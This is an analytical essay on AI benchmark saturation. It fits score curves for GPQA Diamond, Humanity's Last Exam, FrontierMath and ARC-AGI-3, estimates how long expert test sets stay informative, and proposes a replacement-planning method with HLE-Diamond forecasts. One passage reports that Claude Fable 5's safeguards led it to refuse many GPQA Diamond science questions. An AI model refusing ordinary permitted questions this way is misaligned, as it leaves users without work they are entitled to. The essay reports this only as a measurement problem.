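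Models had already passed the 92% ceiling. The AI tool directory There's An AI For That lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 93.2% on 11 December 2025, four months before Krakauer's paper came out. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. A 92% ceiling means that models would never answer about 16 of the 198 questions correctly, but GPT-6 Astra missed only seven.

Krakauer had eight points and a curve with four adjustable parameters, which leaves little data to check the shape. The paper compares shapes using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. The logistic curve got 16.7 and a lopsided S called a Gompertz curve got 16.8, too close to favour either shape. A straight line got 29.6. With so few points, the standard small-sample correction would penalise the curves so heavily that the straight line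 could come out ahead. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

A simple log-odds line with no ceiling would have done better on Diamond. A line through o1's 77.3% in September 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9% in November 2025 gives 97% for October 2026. Starting instead from o3's 87.7% in December 2024, with the same Gemini score as the second point, gives 95%. GPT-6 Astra's score lies between the two. Converting to log-odds helped here, since a line through o1's and Gemini 3 Pro's unconverted scores passes 100% in the summer of 2026. Neither choice of points is strange, although it is easy to pick good ones in hindsight.

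A fitted ceiling can be very unstable while scores are still far below it, as HLE shows. Three scores at equal time intervals are just enough to determine a logistic curve and its ceiling. The HLE record without tools was 8.0% at the end of January 2025, 24.5% at the end of July and 38.3% at the end of January 2026. The logistic curve through these points levels off at about 43%. Around two weeks later, Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 48.4%. If that had been the January record, the same calculation would have put the ceiling at 70%.

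The 43% came from a flattening in scores that reflected only a gap between releases. A fitted curve can't distinguish such a pause from a real limit, and reporting more decimal places doesn't help. Estimating the ceiling requires checking the questions themselves.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used a much larger collection of open-weight models and related GPQA scores to training compute instead of time. Their curve traces the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, with its ceiling estimated from the data rather than fixed in advance. For a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations, that score was 42%.

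Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to scores from one period and checked it against scores from the next, up to March 2025. On GPQA, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above it. The GPQA result is impressive but narrow, since they compared only models within the same range of training compute and did not extend the curve to larger ones. It also shows that a fit depends heavily on which models it includes. The GPQA curve for open models hardly moved in late 2024, when o3 raised the GPQA Diamond record to 87.7%.

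### New training methods, tools and refusals

Extending a curve through past scores means assuming that whatever raised them will continue at the same pace. New training methods break that assumption in both directions. In the summer of 2024, a log-odds line through the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond would have given 78% for late December, which was nine points too low because of OpenAI's reasoning models. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their common scale, with data up to September 2024, and found that the line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had chosen that date as a worst case, and every model that later set a record on their scale was a reasoning model.

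After the jump, extrapolations were too high instead of too low. HLE's record score without tools rose from 8.0% to 18.8% in the three months to April 2025. Extending that rise in log-odds gives 76% for December, twice the actual score of 38%. Metaculus forecasters were also too high that year, but their medians of 49% to 65% were much closer. By August, the curve was more accurate than the forecasters. A line from o1's score to GPT-5's 25.3% gives 42% for December, while the Metaculus median was about 50%. Curve fitting thus has the same weakness around sudden jumps as human forecasters, and it can do worse because people may doubt that a jump will repeat.

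A change in tool use can produce an even stranger forecast. A log-odds line drawn from o1's HLE score through deep research's score a month later reaches 60% in March 2025 and 86% in April. The error is obvious here, but it is harder to notice in a list of 20 scores when some aren't labeled for tool use.

Tools help some models more than others, so subtracting a fixed number of points for them doesn't solve the problem. Wizwand lists the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 at 51.8% with tools and 31.5% without, a difference of about 20 points. For Claude Fable 5 the difference was 5.5 points. Among the models with scores both ways, those that did better without tools generally gained less from them. This may be because stronger models already know more of the facts that others have to look up, though the developers also gave their models different tools. If the gap is closing, scores without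 tools will rise faster than scores with them, so a single line can't fit both.

Anthropic's safeguards also complicate curve fitting, because a model's score can depend on how its refusals are counted. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Vals AI's tests, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. The difference is 2.4 in log-odds, more than the entire rise in HLE scores without tools from January to November 2025.

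## How long new expert question sets stay informative

People who build a question set need some idea of how long it will stay informative, because its successor takes months to prepare. The table covers GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and two newer tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the mathematics test FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-3 is a series of game-like environments whose rules the model has to work out. Although it isn't an expert question set, the table includes it because its scores rose so quickly.

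| Test and release date | First score | Months to 50% | Months to human score | Months to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, November 2023 | 39% | 4 | 10 (OpenAI's recruits) or 13 (GPQA's own experts) | 22 to 30 |
| HLE, January 2025 | 8% | 11 with tools, 13 to 15 without | no score for the whole exam | more than 22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | about 5% | under 14 | no score | 14 |
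| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | under 1% | at most 8 | 8, on an adapted setup | 8 on the adapted setup, longer on the standard one |

GPQA's range runs from Rein's remark in September 2025 to Epoch AI's verdict in May 2026. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solving the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated. Astra took a revised version, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the 5% at launch.

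The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every environment in the benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

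Older mathematics tests lasted longer. In *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, Skuse counts a test as saturated once models score above 90%. By that standard, Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset lasted from 2019 to 2023 and MATH from 2021 to 2024. Skuse thinks the chance of a new test lasting more than a year is shrinking fast.

Even FrontierMath's makers seem to have expected slower progress than occurred. In spring 2026, when the best score on the whole benchmark was 50%, Skuse reported that the makers expected models to saturate it in the next year or two. Models saturated its hardest tier about half a year later.

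### Why a low first score did not mean a long life

Apart from HLE, the tests in the table with lower first scores saturated sooner. Part of the reason is that the newer tests came out when models were improving faster. But a first score would be a poor guide anyway, because it gives the starting point and not the speed. Log-odds, the scale used for fitting curves to scores, make the speeds easier to compare:

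| Test | Scores compared | Months | Rise in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, allowing for guessing | 39% to 91.9% | 24 | 0.15 |
| HLE without tools | 8.0% to 59.0% | 16½ | 0.17 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 14 | 0.47 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 1% to 79% | 8 | 0.74 |

The fastest speed is about five times the slowest. The starting score matters much less, since starting from 1% instead of 5% lengthens the climb to 95% by only 28%. At GPQA's speed, models would have needed almost four years to get through Tier 4.

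How quickly scores rise on a question set probably depends on how much its questions have in common. FrontierMath Tier 4 problems all require advanced mathematics, so a training method that helps with one is likely to help with most of the others. HLE covers subjects as different as algebra and bird anatomy, and getting better at one doesn't teach a model the other.

Shortly after Claude Opus 4.8 came out in spring 2026, ddxgz described ARC-AGI-3 scores as close to 0 in *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*, while Opus 4.8 had 49.8% on HLE without tools. By November, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup had passed even the best HLE score with tools, although the earlier scores had suggested that ARC-AGI-3 would last longer.

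### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Four tests are too few to show which design choices help. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text-based benchmarks using their saturation index, which is close to 1 when the five best models have similar scores. On HLE, the gap between the first and fifth model was 11.4 points, with a standard error of 9.3, which gives an index of 0.22. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the gap was 1 point, with a standard error of 3.4, which gives an index of 0.92.

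They found 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9. But these counts depend heavily on how they calculated standard errors, which was with the square root of the number of questions. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking hardly changed.

In the study's data, the five best models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. The benchmark's index is about 0.88, or "high", when calculated with the square root of its number of questions, but about 0.16, or "low", when calculated with the full 198. The study's ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

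Saturation is only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat it as suggestive rather than as a law of how benchmarks age. Age probably has some effect, since it was one of the two most consistent factors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. The 42.9% figure may be more useful to someone planning a new test, because it means that many tests were saturated within two years.

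The other consistent factor was size: larger tests were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. If HLE had 156 questions instead of 2,500 and models got the same scores, its index would rise from 0.22 to 0.68. A larger test is better at distinguishing models with similar scores, but its questions don't necessarily stay difficult for longer.

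Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation, but they collected benchmarks only up to November 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Mowshowitz. Expert work may slow saturation, but ARC-AGI no longer supports that idea well.

Hiding the answers made no clear difference, and the study concludes that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. That is plausible, since hiding answers stops models from memorising them but not from learning to work them out. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private tests saturated at the same rate as the rest, there would still be a 7% chance of finding none of the four saturated, so even that result would have been only modest evidence that secrecy works.

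The study also looked at each benchmark only once, so it can't show how many months any of them lasted. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) has the same limitation. It scores tests by how well they separate models, how much room is left for improvement and how widely people use them. Tests known to be saturated averaged 0.225 on this index, and active ones averaged 0.605. Such an index can help decide when to retire a test, but predicting when that will happen would require following tests over time.

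### Does careful work make a test last?

On Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch's Greg Burnham points out that GPQA stayed informative for two years even though its makers finished it before reasoning models were "even on the horizon". Some mathematics tests that were supposed to be hard were completely saturated when o1 came out, but GPQA wasn't. Burnham attributes this to the money and effort that went into making GPQA.

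HLE's record doesn't fit this explanation well. Its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. (The 29% refers to the biology and chemistry questions.) Yet HLE has already lasted almost as long as GPQA did, even though AI progress has been faster. FrontierMath also took a lot of expert work, and its hardest tier lasted 14 months.

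Finding wrong answers in a test's answer key probably does little to keep the test informative for longer. Suppose two models differ by 10 points on the sound questions. If 5% of all questions are flawed and neither model gets those right, their scores differ by 9.5 points. If 15% are flawed, they differ by 8.5. The models become slightly harder to tell apart, but they take just as long to master the sound questions. The main benefit of careful review is that people know what a high score means. Checking that the questions are difficult could matter more, and GPQA's makers did that too.

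Burnham also argues that a saturated test is still informative, even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. A high score on GPQA Diamond, for example, is good evidence that a model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, but weaker evidence about wider effects. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, would have predicted in 2020 that models scoring 50% on such questions would change the economy and society much more than they did.

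This defence works for people who want to know what models can do, but not for those who want to compare new models or forecast next year's score, because scores on a saturated test hardly change.

### Tests that expire before they are finished

The podcast's host put the opposing case to Burnham and Adamczewski, saying that most tests now saturate within months, that a very good one lasts a year or two, and that building one can cost millions of dollars. If building a test takes six months, the host added, models may master the questions before anyone publishes them.

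Something like this happened to Adamczewski with MirrorCode, a test in which a model has to rebuild an existing program using its documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code. Adamczewski meant the test to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks during development. They could even rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines that converts formatted text into web pages, a task Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

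Because a test takes time to build, doubling the pace of AI progress cuts its useful life by more than half. Suppose a team chooses questions that models will master in 20 months, then spends six months preparing them. The test is useful for 14 months after release. If progress becomes twice as fast, models master the questions in 10 months, and the test is useful for only four. The team can recover some of that time by preparing the questions faster. Adamczewski guesses that AI already doubles the speed of this kind of work. If preparation took three months instead of six, the test would be useful for seven months.

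Burnham suggests starting with a "trial balloon", a few tasks from the harder end of the planned test. If models solve them while the team is still writing the rest, the team can change its plans. Adamczewski adds that people will pay more for good tests as AI becomes more important, particularly if most others are saturated. That makes sense, but more money can't shorten every step. For example, Burnham personally reviews every problem for one of Epoch AI's tests.

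Some of the broader evidence that benchmarks quickly stop being informative is weaker than it sounds. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one model had scored 80% or more on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. They nevertheless conclude that models had passed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, and that many of the rest would probably follow within one or two years.

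Ten of the 25 unsolved benchmarks were from before 2025, so "nearly all" is too strong. Even if every solved benchmark was also that old, models were still below 80% on 27% of the older ones. Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it, so some scores may be out of date. A score of 80% is also a low bar for saturation, since GPQA Diamond still separated models well at that level.

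Deveci and Ataman's prediction is consistent with Burnham's account of GPQA, which lasted two years. But Burnham sees the loss of old tests as a normal consequence of progress, while Deveci and Ataman think it casts doubt on the long-term value of benchmarks. Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 suggest that planning for a new test to last two years is now too optimistic, though HLE shows that a broad test still can.

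### Giving up one feature of the classic format

The classic reasoning test has four features: it uses only text, the tasks are short, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts do better than AI. In May 2026 Burnham argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that this combination no longer works, and that new tests should give up at least one of the four features to be difficult.

A test can include images or physical objects. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. People could apparently do the task in well under half an hour, though the team tested this only lightly.

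Longer tasks are another option. A single game of Magic: The Gathering is fairly short, but a long run of games would test whether a model learns from experience as people do. Burnham also suggests large software projects, such as writing a compiler as efficient as the ones people use.

Some work is hard to grade automatically, but people already have ways of judging it. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. AI systems could also submit papers to conferences or stories to writing contests.

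Finally, a test can consist of unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI chose problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer can check. According to Skuse, AI had solved one of 15 by spring 2026. That count may be well out of date, because AI has since solved much more famous problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately.

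Tests of this kind cost more, graders may need weeks to produce a score, and the tests may not stay informative for longer. Burnham mentions ARC-AGI as arguably an example of giving up text, yet scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Giving up a feature helps only while models are weak at whatever the new format requires. Optimisation tasks are a partial exception, because a model that beats the best human result can still improve on its own result. Such a task may have no fixed maximum score, so models can't saturate it in the usual way until improvements become very small.

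### Adding new questions

A test's makers can keep changing its questions instead of replacing the whole test. Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that will be updated with corrections and new questions over time. They describe it as a "migration path" for researchers once models approach the limit of the original exam. The Center for AI Safety's *Humanity's Last Exam Dataset Collection Site* has a link for submitting questions and lists contributors by the number accepted.

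New questions can keep a test difficult and reduce the advantage of models that have memorised old answers, but they also make scores from different editions no longer comparable. Suppose a model scores 70% on the first edition, and the organisers then replace a fifth of the questions with new ones, of which it solves only 10%. Its score falls to 58% although the model hasn't changed. A forecast that models would reach 75% by a certain date could then fail because of the new questions.

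New questions can also distort comparisons between models. If the organisers reject every question that model A answers correctly, A will score poorly on the new part by design. Model B may be no better overall but will solve some questions that A happened to miss, so B will score higher. Filtering with several models reduces this problem, but models not used in the filtering still have an advantage.

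The organisers can keep the editions comparable by leaving some questions unchanged and reporting the score on those separately. The shared set has to be fairly large, because at a score of 70%, 200 questions give a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points and 500 give about 2. The old questions also become easier over time and may leak into training data, so comparisons based on them gradually become less reliable. The organisers can also run old models on each new edition, but this costs money and becomes impossible once developers withdraw those models.

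A regularly updated test can still fail to separate the best models. LiveBench adds new questions regularly to avoid leaked answers, but Akhtar and colleagues gave it an index of 0.99, one of the highest in their study. Its top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another. This was probably stagnation rather than saturation, since the scores were still well below 100%.

### Planning for replacement

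The forecasting record suggests a simple method that the makers of a question set could follow before releasing it.

They should start by estimating the ceiling, because every later step depends on it. Independent experts can check a random sample of questions without seeing the official answers. If they find that 20 of 200 are flawed, the estimated ceiling is 90%, with a range of roughly 86% to 94%. Checking only the questions that models miss would make the ceiling look too low, because flawed questions are more common among those.

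Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, published an estimate of how often experts disagree with its answers only after the release. They now report disagreement with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. If every disagreement meant a wrong answer, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. This ceiling could be higher, because the experts who checked the answers can also be wrong. The estimate would have been useful to forecasters in early 2025, especially those betting on scores of 85% or 95%.

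The makers should then name the score at which they will replace the test, leaving room for one or two more measurable differences between models. On a test with 1,000 questions, two models near 90% must differ by about 2.6 points for the difference to be reliable. If the ceiling is 95%, then 90% is a sensible replacement score, because there is room for only about two more differences of that size. On a test with 200 questions, the gap must be almost 6 points, so the makers would have to replace the test at a lower score. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend setting rules for revision and retirement while designing a test.

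The next step is to give a range of dates for reaching that score. How quickly scores rose on earlier tests is a better basis for this range than the first score. The range should be wide, because those speeds differ so much and a new training method can arrive at any time. Burnham thinks large jumps in ability come every 18 months or so. If that is right and a test is released at a random time, the next jump will come nine months later on average.

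The early end of the range matters most for planning. If a new test takes six months to build, its makers need to start at least six months before the earliest plausible replacement date, because waiting until the old test is nearly saturated would leave a period without an informative test.

Finally, the makers should publish forecasts for particular dates, with ranges and resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Best Humanity's Last Exam score at EOY 2025* (2025) is a useful model. It had a closing date, and it showed the range of the forecasts as well as the median. But it left the use of tools unclear. Good criteria would cover at least these points:

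- which edition of the test counts, and what happens if its makers change the questions
- whether models may use tools, and how many attempts they get at each question
- whether questions with images count
- how to treat refusals
- whose measurements count, and by what date

Forecasters also have to consider whether anyone will run the test, as the GPQA market on beating the experts showed. A test's makers can reduce this uncertainty by promising to run the leading models themselves on the forecast dates.

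### Applying the method to HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond, the corrected 1,000-question version of HLE, is recent and not yet saturated. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). No independent estimate of the ceiling seems to exist, so the calculation below assumes 95%, which makes the replacement score 90%.

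The slow forecast uses a rise in log-odds of 0.15 per month, the speed measured on GPQA, and the fast one uses 0.47, the speed measured on Tier 4. The middle forecast uses 0.25, which is a judgement rather than a measured speed.

| Date | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | 80% | 85% | 92% |
| End of June 2027 | 85% | 90% | 94% |
| End of December 2027 | 91% | 94% | 95% |
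| Date of reaching 90% | November 2027 | June 2027 | February 2027 |

Scores on HLE itself rose at close to the rate the slow forecast assumes, and HLE-Diamond resembles HLE more than it resembles a mathematics test, which is a reason to take the slow forecast seriously. But Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November and scored 6.5 points higher than Opus 5.5 on the original exam with tools. The HLE-Diamond record may therefore already be above the 68% used here, which would make all three dates somewhat too late.

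The later dates depend heavily on the ceiling. If it is 92% instead of 95%, the slow forecast has scores reaching 90% in April 2028 instead of November 2027. A score of 90% would also be too close to that ceiling to be a good replacement score, so the makers would have to choose a lower one. They could resolve most of the uncertainty about the ceiling by having experts check 200 questions.

A published forecast of HLE-Diamond scores at the end of June 2027 could give a median of 90% and a range of 85% to 94%. It should specify the 1,000 questions used in October 2026, including those with images, with one attempt per question and no tools. Refusals should count as wrong answers, and the result should come from Artificial Analysis or the Center for AI Safety. If HLE-Diamond's makers correct some questions, the forecast should still use the October 2026 edition.

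If the fast forecast is right, models will reach 90% in February 2027. If a successor takes six months to build, work on it should have begun in August 2026. Under the middle forecast, work should begin this month. HLE-Diamond's makers would therefore do well to start now with a small set of trial questions, even though the best measured model still misses almost a third of the current questions.
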